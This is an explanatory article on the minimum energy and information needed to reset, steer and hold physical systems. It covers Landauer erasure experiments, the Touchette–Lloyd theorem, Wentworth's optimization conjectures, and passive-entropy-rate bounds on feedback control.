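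A lighter, less damped memory takes less extra work to reset quickly. Dago and colleagues' cantilever came within 10% of the limit in resets of about 100 milliseconds. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) later used a similar beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second and settles in around two milliseconds. They trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam to find resets that used little work and rarely failed, then tried those resets on the real beam. For slow resets, their simulations give an excess of about 3.9 kT divided by the duration in milliseconds, which is some 2,000 times less than the excess for Bérut and colleagues' bead at the same duration.

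When the reset was shorter than the beam's settling time, the 1/τ curve from the slow resets no longer fit the data. A simple hand-designed reset soon failed more than 10% of the time, while the learned ones failed between 0.1% and 1% of the time and used much less work. The beam had too little time to pass heat to the air, so it warmed up. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) attributes the extra work in lightly damped memories mainly to this warming, and in heavily damped ones to friction.

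The warming also raises the minimum work. Merging two wells into one without releasing heat doubles the beam's temperature and raises its average thermal energy from kT to 2kT. The reset therefore takes at least kT of work instead of kT ln 2, as *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) also found. Barros and colleagues add a friction term by imagining a demon that reads the bit and moves the beam only if it is in the wrong well. This raises the minimum for a one-millisecond reset to about 2kT, and the learned resets came close to it.

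Going slower doesn't save energy in every device. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) models a circuit that needs constant voltages across its transistors, and such circuits dissipate power for as long as an operation lasts.

### A colder memory

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling the memory seems an obvious way to save energy. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) worked at 4.2 K, where kT ln 2 is 4 × 10⁻²³ joules. Their bit was the position of a vortex, a small whirl of current in a superconducting film. Pushing it back and forth between two wells took as little as four times kT ln 2 per cycle. The steady oscillating force never erased the bit, so the experiment did not test Landauer's principle. In their simulations, however, the work for a reset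 was within a factor of ten of the limit.

The limit at 4.2 K is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but a refrigerator still has to move the heat into the room. The room must receive the full entropy of one bit, k ln 2, which at 300 K requires 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. With an ideal refrigerator, the total work for the reset is therefore the same as for a memory at room temperature.

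### From one well to one exact state

After a perfect reset the bead is in the left well, but it still jitters there, so its exact microscopic state remains uncertain. A controller could aim for a much narrower target, a single exact state.

In classical physics, by the logarithmic rule, the work needed to confine a particle to part of a box grows without limit as that region shrinks to a point. But a quantum system with d distinct states cannot have a target narrower than one state, called a pure state, which has zero entropy. If all d states are equally likely at the start, reaching a chosen pure state releases at least kT ln d of heat. For two states this minimum is again kT ln 2.

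The third law of thermodynamics seems to conflict with this finite figure. In Walther Nernst's version, cooling a system to absolute zero takes infinite resources. A system at absolute zero is certain to be in its lowest-energy state, so if that state is unique, cooling the system perfectly is the same task as resetting it perfectly to a pure state. *Time-cost-error trade-off relation in thermodynamics* (2024) proves a general version of the law for systems whose next change depends only on their present state. Reaching zero error in these systems takes either infinite time or infinite cost, where the cost includes the rate of entropy production.

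Taranto, Bakhshinezhad and colleagues (2023), in *Landauer vs. Nernst*, reconcile the two principles by adding a third resource, control complexity, which measures how elaborate the controller's operation must be. With an outside source of work, perfect cooling requires one of energy, time or control complexity to be unlimited, while the other two can stay finite.

### Three ways to reach a pure state

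Their basic operation is a swap. Take a bit whose two states have the same energy and are equally likely. The controller also has a second two-state system, the machine, whose upper state lies an energy g above its lower state. At temperature T the machine is in its upper state with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(g/kT))

which is small if g is large. The controller swaps the states of the bit and the machine. The bit is now in the wrong state with probability p, and the machine is in its upper state half the time. This takes an average of g(1/2 − p) of work, which the machine releases as heat when it returns to equilibrium.

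For a 1% failure rate, the gap must be 4.6 kT, and the swap takes 2.25 kT of work, about 3.5 times the minimum in the table above. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 1.15 kT of work, so a perfect swap would need an infinite gap and infinite energy.

A more patient controller swaps the bit with a series of machines that have gradually larger gaps. With equal steps up to the same final gap of 4.6 kT, two swaps take 1.31 kT, ten take 0.75 kT and a hundred take 0.65 kT. The excess falls roughly as one over the number of swaps, much as the friction loss falls with the duration of a slow reset. In the limit of infinitely many tiny steps the total work is

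W = ∫ kT ln[(1 − p)/p] dp = kT [ln 2 − h(ε)]

with the integral running from ε to 1/2. This is the minimum for an imperfect reset, reached by a specific procedure. If the gaps also grow without limit, ε goes to zero and the work approaches kT ln 2. Energy stays finite here, but the number of steps does not.

The controller can also combine the whole series into a single operation. The work and the final state are the same as before, but the operation has to act on an unlimited number of machines at once, each in the correct way.

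Taranto and colleagues first measure control complexity by the *effective dimension*, the size of the part of the joint state space that an operation changes. They list the following protocols for perfect cooling, where "Landauer" means the minimum energy and "time" means the number of operations.

| System to be cooled | Energy | Time | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| d states | Unlimited | 1 | d(d − 1)/2 |
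| d states | Landauer | Unlimited | d(d − 1)/2 |
| d states | Landauer | 1 | Unlimited |
| Oscillator | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited (Gaussian) |
| Oscillator | Landauer | Unlimited | Unlimited (Gaussian) |
| Oscillator | Finite, above Landauer | Unlimited | 1 (non-Gaussian) |
| Oscillator | Landauer | 1 | Unlimited (Gaussian) |

The first three rows are the single swap, the series of swaps and the combined operation. The oscillator rows show a weakness in the measure. Gaussian operations, such as sending light through a beam splitter, have infinite effective dimension because they act on all of an oscillator's infinitely many energy levels, yet many laboratories perform them routinely.

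Taranto and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the *energy-gap variety*, which is the number of different energy gaps in the machine within a given range. They prove that a single operation can cool perfectly at the Landauer cost only if it couples the system to infinitely many different gaps, spaced closely enough to cover the whole range. In the series of swaps, for example, every jump to a noticeably larger gap wastes some work, and only a continuous range of gaps eliminates this waste.

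This measure is closer to practical difficulty, since coupling a system precisely to many closely spaced gaps is hard with any equipment. It still gives little guidance on how to cool well with limited means. Taranto and colleagues compared two protocols using machines of the same total dimension and found that the simpler one, a sequence of swaps, used less energy than a single operation that would be harder to build.

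### Cooling with heat alone

The swaps need an outside source of work and precise control. A heat engine instead takes heat from a hot body and releases heat to the surroundings, and the controller only switches interactions on and off. Taranto and colleagues show that such an engine cannot reach the Landauer limit if the hot body's temperature is finite.

The reason is that heat brings entropy with it. Suppose the engine draws heat Q from a body at temperature T_H to reset a bit, while the surroundings are at the lower temperature T. The bit's energy does not change, so all of Q ends up in the surroundings and raises their entropy by Q/T. This increase must cover the entropy lost by the hot body, Q/T_H, as well as the k ln 2 removed from the bit. It follows that

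Q ≥ kT ln 2 / (1 − T/T_H)

Taranto and colleagues call the general form of this result the Carnot–Landauer limit. If the hot body is at 600 K and the surroundings are at 300 K, the engine needs at least twice the Landauer amount. The two limits agree only if the hot body is infinitely hot.

Unlimited energy is also no longer enough for perfect cooling. Without outside work, an operation can swap only states with the same total energy. If the operation has finite complexity, some probability always remains in states it cannot reach, however much heat the engine draws. Perfect cooling with a heat engine therefore requires unlimited time or unlimited control complexity, and with either one the engine can approach the Carnot–Landauer limit.

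### How much a nearly perfect reset needs

At any failure rate above zero, the energy, time and control complexity required can all be finite, and even small. Any single operation on an evenly random bit, however complex, leaves a failure rate of at least half of e^(−g/kT), where g is now the largest energy gap in the machine. A failure rate of one in a trillion thus requires a gap of at least 27 kT. One swap with a slightly larger gap achieves this rate and takes about 14 kT of work, or 20 times the Landauer limit. More swaps bring the work down towards kT ln 2. A narrower target requires more energy, but the minimum levels off as the failure rate falls, and only a failure rate of exactly zero requires an unlimited amount of at least one of these resources.

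## Guessing a hidden string: how much information about the world steering requires

Resetting a bit requires no knowledge of its value, because one operation sends both 0 and 1 to 0. But no single dial setting opens every combination lock, so someone who wants to open a particular lock must either know something about it or try combinations one by one.

### The five-bit game

Suppose a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, each with equal probability. A player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player's aim is to make the output as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy.

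A player who sees nothing can do very little. Entering 00000 is useless, because a match then changes nothing. If she enters 11111, the output is 00000 in two cases out of 32, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings in one case. The entropy is

(2/32) log₂ 16 + (30/32) log₂ 32 = 4.94 bits

compared with 5 bits for the original string. If she sees the first bit, she can copy it and fill in the rest with 1s, which doubles her chance of a match. The table continues this strategy up to all five bits.

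| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The player gains little from seeing part of the combination until she has seen nearly all of it. The first bit she sees removes less than a tenth of a bit of extra entropy, and the fifth removes 2.83 bits.

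### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A blind policy takes no account of the system's state, though it may choose at random, while the actions of a sighted policy depend on the state. Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much better a sighted policy can do:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

Here X is the starting state, A the action and Y the final state. The left side is the entropy the policy removes. B is the most entropy any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action.

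In the five-bit game, B is 1 bit. A blind player removes 1 bit if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal chance, and she enters 11111, because the output is then always 00000. For a player who sees the whole string, the theorem's upper limit on the reduction is 1 + 5 = 6 bits, and she achieves 5.

Touchette and Lloyd describe feedback control as essentially a zero-sum game, in which each bit of information removes at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind control could. This limit applies to the total, but a single additional bit can exceed it, as the fifth bit of information in the guessing game does by removing 2.83 bits of entropy.

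Information also doesn't guarantee success. A player who sees the whole string and enters the opposite of every bit has 5 bits of mutual information with it, but she never matches it and removes no entropy.

Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones illustrate the two terms on the right. Earplugs muffle sound without any information about it, so any entropy reduction they achieve falls within B. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy that cancels it. Because their output depends on the sound, they can do things earplugs cannot, such as blocking an engine's hum while letting voices through. To remove more entropy than the best blind device could, headphones need at least one bit of information about the sound for each extra bit removed.

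In 2004, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a short proof. Take all the cases in which a sighted policy chooses one particular action, a. Within those cases it does exactly what a blind policy that always chose a would do, only with a different starting distribution. The entropy it removes there is therefore at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

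H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

where H(X|A) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once the action is known. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). It follows that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B

The proof uses no physics, so it applies to a string in a computer game as well as to a gas. If the system exchanges heat with its surroundings, each bit of mutual information can yield up to kT ln 2 of work, as in Szilard's engine. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions an analogous limit on physical entropy for controllers that measure and act repeatedly.

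### When a bit of information removes a bit of entropy

The theorem is most informative when B is zero. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller chooses blindly, neither action reduces the entropy. A controller with a perfect sensor flips the switch whenever it is at 1, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy.

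If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits, the same as the faulty measurement in Szilard's engine. In a tenth of cases the switch ends at 1, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has again removed as much entropy as the theorem allows.

Now suppose the switch starts at 0 nine times in ten. A reading of 1 is then equally likely to be correct or an error, and flipping the switch in response gains nothing. Each reading still supplies 0.21 bits of information, but a controller who acts on it removes no entropy.

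A similar rule holds for positions. Suppose an object is somewhere in a one-metre interval, and the controller can slide it but cannot compress the range of its possible positions. If she measures its position to the nearest centimetre and slides it accordingly, she can be sure of its final position only to within a centimetre. Each additional bit of measurement halves this range. The information required therefore follows the same logarithmic rule as the minimum work for confining a particle.

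How the controller responds to a noisy reading also matters. Suppose the object's position and the sensor's errors both follow bell curves of the same width. The reading then supplies half a bit, but a controller who moves the object by the full amount of the reading replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's error. If she moves it by half that amount, the variance of its position halves, which removes all of the half bit. In the general rule given by Touchette and Lloyd, the controller multiplies the full correction by P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the position and N is the variance of the sensor's errors.

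### A baseline that is too generous

An observer can also use the theorem in reverse to infer from a policy's results how much information it must be using. The player who sees four bits removes 2.17 bits of entropy. Subtracting B shows that her actions must carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, though they actually carry 4 bits.

Testing her on a different starting distribution improves the estimate. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, her guess is always right and she removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the theorem guarantees at least 3 bits of information. An observer who also sees her actions can use H(Y|A) instead of H(Y), which raises the guaranteed minimum for the original game from 1.17 to 3.06 bits. But someone who sees both the strings and her actions could usually calculate the mutual information directly.

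The estimates are low because B is the best result for any blind policy from any starting distribution, even one that never occurs. Using only the actual distribution would be stricter, but it would make the theorem false. For example, in a harsher game, a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. Suppose the computer chooses between two strings with equal chance. A player who sees its choice uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. The best blind player is wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. With that result as the baseline, the inequality would cap the sighted player's entropy reduction at −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but she removes 1 bit.

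B is zero in the harsher game, because a blind player can at best keep the entropy from increasing. The theorem then gives better estimates. For the player who sees four bits, with strings that end in 1, it guarantees the full 4 bits.

In other cases the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out suitably equipped. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has clearly used information about the weather. It removes 0.92 bits of entropy, from 1 bit for the weather to 0.08 bits for success or failure. But a blind agent that always stays at home always fails. Its result has zero entropy, so it removes the full bit and B is at least 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the first agent used at least −0.08 bits of information.

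### Entropy and goals

The agent that stays at home does well in the theorem because entropy measures only how predictable a result is, not whether anyone wants it. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021), separates a goal into these two parts, making the result predictable and making it the one that is wanted.

He starts from a utility function, which gives each possible state a number for how desirable it is, and turns it into a probability distribution, the goal model. In the simplest version, each extra unit of utility doubles a state's probability. An efficient code for this distribution uses short descriptions for probable states and long ones for improbable states, with −log₂ of the probability as the length in bits. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average length of the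 description. That average has two parts:

average length = H(outcome) + D(outcome ‖ goal model)

The second part, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For example, suppose the goal model assigns four states probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so that their descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. If the system is actually equally likely to be in any of the four, the average description length is 2.25 bits, of which 2 bits are entropy and 0.25 bits are divergence. An agent that forces the system into the fourth state removes all the entropy but raises the divergence to 3 bits, so the total rises to 3 bits. Forcing the system into the first state lowers the total to 1 bit.

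The total entropy of a system and its surroundings cannot fall. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* notes that in such cases an agent can reduce only the divergence. The agent can still achieve its goal by moving entropy into things it doesn't care about. The goal model treats all states of those things as equally good, so the extra disorder doesn't affect utility.

A commenter on johnswentworth's post objected that achieving a goal may require hardly any narrowing of the possible states. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so ensuring that the world ends up in a liked state narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however strongly the agent prefers the liked states to the others.

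Replacing entropy with utility does not repair the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, because it makes the baseline even harder to beat. A blind agent that always takes an umbrella succeeds every time in a world where it always rains. If the baseline may use any starting distribution, no sighted agent can beat it, and we can't infer anything about information from the inequality.

A theorem from August 2026 avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best blind policy for the actual weather. For each kind of weather, the theorem uses the divergence of the agent's results from a goal distribution, taken in the opposite order from Wentworth's. If the goal is certain success, this divergence is −log₂ of the chance of success. The best blind policy is to toss a coin on whether to take the umbrella. This succeeds half the time in either weather, so its divergence is 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella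 never succeeds on dry days, so its divergence on those days is infinite.

According to the theorem, the agent's information about the weather must be at least the reduction in divergence compared with the best blind policy, minus a correction. For an agent that always succeeds, the correction is zero and the minimum is 1 bit, which is what it needs. For the 99% agent, the reduction is 0.986 bits. If it takes the wrong equipment in the remaining 1% of cases, its choices carry only 0.92 bits of information about the weather, so the inequality would be false without the correction.

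The author used the AI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol significantly for help with the proofs, but the case of perfect success can be checked by hand. Let a blind agent choose each action as often as the sighted agent does overall. For any given weather, let q be the probability that the blind agent chooses an action the sighted agent would have used. The blind agent then succeeds with probability at least q, so its divergence is at most −log₂ q bits, while the sighted agent's choice carries at least −log₂ q bits of information about that weather. Averaged over the weather, the sighted agent therefore has at least as much information as the blind agent's divergence, which the best blind policy can only lower.

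The new baseline is also easier to calculate than B, which can require a search through every possible starting distribution. The paper gives a procedure that starts with a blind policy that chooses all actions equally often and improves it step by step, with a known limit on the remaining error.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

Wentworth made the related conjecture that observing n bits allows an agent at most n additional bits of optimization.

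He redefined bits of optimization as how much an onlooker could learn about an agent's randomly chosen goal from the outcome of its actions. An agent that can bring about whichever of 2ᵏ outcomes its goal requires can perform k bits of optimization. Suppose the agent chooses a bit, and the outcome is 0 if it matches a random bit in the environment and 1 otherwise. An agent that can't see the random bit has no influence on the odds, so it can perform zero bits of optimization. If it sees the random bit, it can produce whichever outcome it wants, so one observed bit allows one bit of optimization, as the conjecture predicts.

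Wentworth then found a counterexample. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. If the agent enters the right password, its message becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is all zeros. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds with a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, so it can perform only about a billionth of a bit of optimization on average. Seeing the 50-bit password raises this to about a million bits.

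The gain is roughly exponential in the number of bits observed. Each bit of the password the agent learns doubles its chance of guessing the rest, much as in the five-bit game, so it also doubles the average number of bits that get through.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which concerns the entropy an agent removes, while Wentworth's measure concerns the number of outcomes it can choose among. Without the password, the outcome is almost certainly all zeros, so there is almost no entropy to remove. The password gives the agent more outcomes to choose from without making the outcome any more predictable once the goal is fixed.

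The two measures are closer if the message replaces a million random bits already stored in a register. An agent with the password can then remove a million bits of entropy using 50 bits of information. The theorem still holds because B is also about a million bits. If the password were a fixed string, a blind policy could enter it every time and overwrite the register. The password only triggers the overwriting mechanism, which removes the entropy as friction does for the marble in the bowl. Erasing a million random bits this way must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat at 300 K.

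### What a password needs in order to work

A model world made of a single tape of N bits makes these other requirements explicit. One part of the tape holds what the agent observes, another holds its action, and a third is the target. The laws of this world are a list of reversible instructions, so they can't destroy any information on the tape.

Each instruction is a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third, the control bit, is 1. A simple lock compares two bits, the key and the password, and swaps a message bit into the target if they match. It needs three gates and two spare bits that start as 0 and 1:

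1. If the key is 1, swap the two spare bits.
2. If the password is 1, swap them again.
3. If the second spare bit is now 1, swap the message bit with the target bit.

After step 2, the second spare bit is 1 exactly when the key and password match. The spare bits act as fuel because they start in a known state but end in one that depends on whether there was a match, so the lock cannot reliably reuse them for another comparison. Repeating step 2 and then step 1 would restore them but would make the program longer. Some worlds need no fuel. If the basic instruction swaps two bits whenever two control bits are both 1, one instruction is enough for a simple lock.

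The final step has to swap the message with the target's old bits, because copying the message over the target would erase them. An agent that wants to write a million chosen bits therefore needs a million bits of tape that already hold its message, even if it knows the password. Afterwards, that part of the tape holds the target's old bits.

The agent also has to know the rules. On a tape of a billion bits, specifying the position of one bit takes 30 bits, so each Fredkin gate takes 90 bits to describe and the simple lock takes 270. With the four-bit instruction, describing a million swaps one by one takes 120 million bits, far more than the million bits of optimization they produce. But if the positions follow in sequence, a loop can describe the swaps in about 140 bits by giving the four starting positions and the number of repetitions. A short password can have a large effect only because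 the rules are regular enough for the agent to know them in compressed form.

In some worlds, the information needed about the rules is the same for any goal that does not value all states equally, so a narrower target does not raise it. Suppose a world has n states, the agent can take m different actions in each, and every set of rules is equally likely beforehand. Since the labels on the actions are arbitrary, each of the mⁿ ways to assign one action to each state is equally likely to be the best policy. The best policy therefore carries n log₂ m bits of information about the rules, or 64 bits for a world with 32 states and four actions.

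A lock also has to exist before anyone can use its key. A 40-bit password to a leading player's account in an online game gives a thief control over everything the player has accumulated, but only because the game's designers built the account system and the player spent years filling the account. The model doesn't explain where locks come from. Someone can always choose laws that make one particular lock short and free of fuel, though this may disadvantage other programs. It is an open question whether locks would arise under laws that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

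Even an agent with the right key loses control gradually if it knows only some of the rules. Suppose that a fraction u of the instructions is unknown to the agent, and that each of these changes one bit somewhere on the tape. If the agent is keeping track of n of the N bits, the chance that an unknown instruction spoils one of them is n/N. After t instructions, the number of bits it can still rely on is

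n(t) = n(0) e^(−ut/N)

With 1% of the instructions unknown and a tape of a billion bits, the agent loses half of what it knew after about 70 billion instructions. It has to keep measuring to keep its control, so it needs a steady supply of new information in addition to what it knew at the start.

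## Holding a particle in place: the continuing cost of staying on target

A reset bit does not stay reset forever. The silica bead in the first laboratory test of Landauer's principle would eventually have crossed its barrier by chance, and an agent that knows only some of the rules gradually loses track of the bits it controls. Hitting a target means bringing a system into it once, which requires at least a fixed amount of energy or information. Holding means keeping the system there while disturbances push it out. Each disturbance adds entropy that the controller has to remove, so the minimum is a rate, in bits per second or watts.

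A target that is easy to reach can be hard to hold, and vice versa. It is easy to stand a pencil on its point for an instant but very hard to keep it balanced, while a book takes work to lift onto a high shelf but none to keep there.

### Balancing a stick

Some systems leave their targets even without noise. Suppose a system's distance from its target doubles every second, and the controller measures the system's position to within a millimetre. A second later, the uncertainty has grown to two millimetres. One bit of measurement halves it, so the controller needs at least one bit per second to keep the uncertainty from growing. At a lower rate, the system eventually escapes, however strongly the controller can push.

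The data rate theorem extends this to systems that can deviate in several directions at once. In a linear system, a deviation in each of certain directions is multiplied by a constant factor λ at every step. The lowest information rate that can stabilize the system, in bits per step, is

R = Σ log₂ |λ|

where the sum covers only the directions in which deviations grow. The system corrects the others by itself. As *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes, the critical rate depends only on the product of the growth factors. If the messages to the controller pass through a noisy channel, each growing direction needs its own reliable stream of messages, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*.

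For continuous motion, the minimum information rate in nats per second is the sum of the growth rates. A one-metre stick with its weight at the top falls away from the vertical at a growth rate of √(g/l), or 3.1 per second, so balancing it takes at least 3.1 nats, or 4.5 bits, per second. A ten-centimetre stick takes at least 14 bits per second.

The formula does not include the target's width. Without noise, any rate above the minimum can achieve any precision, because each surplus bit further reduces the uncertainty. The theorem also gives a minimum of zero for a speck of dust in still air, because its deviations do not grow in any direction, yet the speck still wanders off. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that noise requires fundamentally different methods from those that work for stabilizing a system near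 a point.

### Information at the rate that entropy grows

A bound that includes noise appeared in 2026. Imagine switching off the control for an instant. The system's entropy starts to rise, and the speed at which it does so is the passive entropy rate, Ṡₚ. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that

İ ≥ Ṡₚ

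where İ is the rate at which information flows from the system into the control actions. It counts only new information, meaning what the system's history reveals about the next action beyond what earlier actions already reveal.

The proof divides each short time step into a push by the controller and a disturbance by the noise. To keep the system's distribution the same, the push must remove as much entropy as the disturbance adds. A push of known size shifts the whole distribution without narrowing it. To narrow it, the controller has to push different states differently, which takes information about the state. Without this information, the controller can remove no entropy. Each nat of information lets the controller remove at most one nat of entropy, as in Touchette and Lloyd's one-shot theorem.

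The proof assumes that the uncontrolled motion depends only on the system's present state. The system need not be linear, or even be a physical object with a temperature.

### A bit that flips by itself

Suppose a bit flips at random at an average rate γ, and a controller wants it to be 0 for a share p of the time. The bound is then

İ ≥ γ (2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)]

| Share of time correct | Minimum information (nats per 1/γ) |
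|---|---|
| 70% | 0.34 |
| 99% | 4.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.89 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 |

Each tenfold cut in the permitted error adds about 2.3 nats per 1/γ, without limit, whereas a single reset removes at most 0.69 nats, however reliable it is. Holding differs because all the time the bit spends wrong after a flip counts toward the permitted error, so a stricter target requires detecting each flip sooner.

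Leighton and colleagues also found a control rule that reaches the minimum in cases like this one. From the system's present state, the controller calculates how likely the system is to have been in each possible state a moment earlier, if noise alone had moved it. The controller then picks one of those earlier states at random, according to these probabilities, and puts the system there.

For the bit, this means flipping a wrong bit at the rate γp/(1 − p) and a correct one at the rate γ(1 − p)/p. At 70%, the controller therefore flips a correct bit at the rate 0.43γ. It needs less information than a controller that flips only wrong bits, because every flip by that controller reveals that the bit was certainly wrong, and actions that reveal more about the system require more information. Solving the equations at 70% gives about 0.46 nats per 1/γ for the controller that flips only wrong bits,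 compared with 0.34 for the optimal rule.

A simpler controller can also get close to the minimum. Suppose it checks the bit with a perfect sensor every 0.002/γ and flips the bit if it is wrong. This keeps the bit correct 99.9% of the time on average. Only about one reading in 500 finds an error, so each reading carries 0.014 nats. With 500 readings per 1/γ, the controller gathers 7.2 nats in that time, 4% above the minimum.

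The figure of 7.2 nats applies when the controller compresses its record of readings before erasing it. If it instead stores each reading in a separate memory cell and clears the cells with a general-purpose reset, it needs kT ln 2 of work for every reading, even though nearly all the readings are the same. The total is then 347 kT per 1/γ, about 50 times the minimum.

Measuring more often is worthwhile only up to a point. Zhang, Komura and You (2026), in *An Informational Route to Negative Mobility*, simulated a self-propelled particle joined by a spring to a passive one. At regular intervals, a controller read which side the passive particle was on and turned the self-propelled particle away from it. More frequent readings helped the pair move against a load, but the benefit levelled off while the minimum cost of processing the readings kept rising in inverse proportion to the interval.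 The pair was most efficient at a moderate interval.

### A bead in water

A bit has one way to go wrong, but a particle in a fluid wanders continuously. The variance of its position along one direction grows by 2D every second, where D is the diffusion constant. Suppose a controller keeps the position in a bell curve of width σ, whose entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²). If the control stops, σ² starts to grow at the rate 2D, so

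Ṡₚ = ½ × 2D/σ² = D/σ²

The particle takes roughly σ²/D to wander out of the target, and the controller needs about one nat of information each time. A target ten times narrower therefore needs a hundred times the information rate, because the particle leaves it a hundred times sooner. A bit, by contrast, leaves its correct state at the same rate γ however small the allowed error, so its minimum information rate grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

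A bead one micrometre across in water at 300 K has a diffusion constant of about 0.5 square micrometres per second. The last column below converts nats to energy at kT per nat.

| Width held | Time to wander out | Minimum information (nats per second) | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 20 ms | 50 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ W |
| 10 nm | 0.2 ms | 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ W |
| 1 nm | 2 µs | 500,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ W |

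These figures are for one direction, and holding the bead in all three takes three times as much. The square law fails for targets much narrower than a nanometre, because the bead coasts instead of diffusing over times shorter than about a tenth of a microsecond.

Narrowing the target from 10 nm to 1 nm takes only 2.3 more nats if the bead has to reach it just once, but holding the bead there takes an extra 495,000 nats per second.

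The optimal rule is to pull the bead towards the centre at a speed of 2D/σ² times its distance from the centre, while shaking it at random as strongly as the water does. The shaking saves information for the same reason that deliberate errors do for the bit. Without it, each pull would be exactly proportional to the bead's distance and would reveal its exact position, which takes unlimited information.

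If the particle is also unstable, with deviations that grow at a rate λ, the two requirements add up:

İ ≥ λ + D/σ²

The first term is the minimum from the data rate theorem, and the second is the extra information needed for precision despite noise. Leighton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a particle in a landscape shaped like a sombrero, with a central peak and a circular valley around it. In their units, the data rate theorem gives a minimum of 2 nats per unit of time for holding the particle on the peak and zero for a point in the valley. For a width of a tenth of the valley's radius, their formula gives about 202 nats per unit of time on the peak and 198 in the valley. At that precision, nearly all the information is used to counter noise, so the target's stability makes little difference.

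They proved that running the noise backwards is optimal when the uncontrolled motion is the same everywhere, as it is for a free bead. They had no proof for other cases, but the method came close to the bound in simulations of the sombrero, and they conjecture that it does so more generally.

Staying on a loose target can take very little information. A bacterium swimming towards food has to keep its heading roughly right despite random turning. Climbing the gradient at 99% of top speed takes at least 50D_r nats per second, where D_r measures how fast the heading wanders, and 99.9% takes ten times as much. At low information rates, the climbing speed grows as the square root of the rate, so even a little information is useful. The estimated information rates for real bacteria are around a hundredth of a bit per second.

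A bacterium can usually sense only whether conditions are getting better or worse, not which way it is facing. Leighton and colleagues proved that when such a cell has very little information, its best strategy is to swim straight and sometimes reverse, as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Vibrio cholerae* do. *E. coli* instead turns to a random new heading, which works markedly worse with the same amount of information.

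### From information to energy

Assigning an energy of kT to each nat needs some justification, because the bound on information does not involve energy. Ehrich, Still and Sivak (2022), in *Energetic cost of feedback control*, stress that the controller is itself a physical object and that control requires work. Leighton and colleagues show that the controller must release heat at a rate of at least kT times the passive entropy rate if its pushes depend only on its own internal state. A motor that follows a computer's instructions meets this condition, but a spring does not, because its force depends directly on the particle's position.

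*Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (Horowitz, Zhou and England, 2017) had already derived the same minimum without mentioning information. It considers a system in which heat causes jumps between states of fixed energy. A controller can add driven jumps but cannot prevent the thermal ones, so the system keeps leaking out of the target and losing free energy. The controller must supply power at least equal to the rate at which the system would lose free energy at the moment the control stopped.

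For two states the minimum is

power ≥ J (kT ln ρ + ΔE)

where J is the net rate at which the system leaks out of the target state, ρ is the ratio of time spent in the target to time spent outside it, and ΔE is how far the target's energy lies above the other state's. If the energies are equal, this is exactly kT times the bound for the flipping bit. The continuous version gives kT × D/σ² for the bead. Two different arguments, one about what a controller must know and one about what it must dissipate, thus arrive at the same cost.

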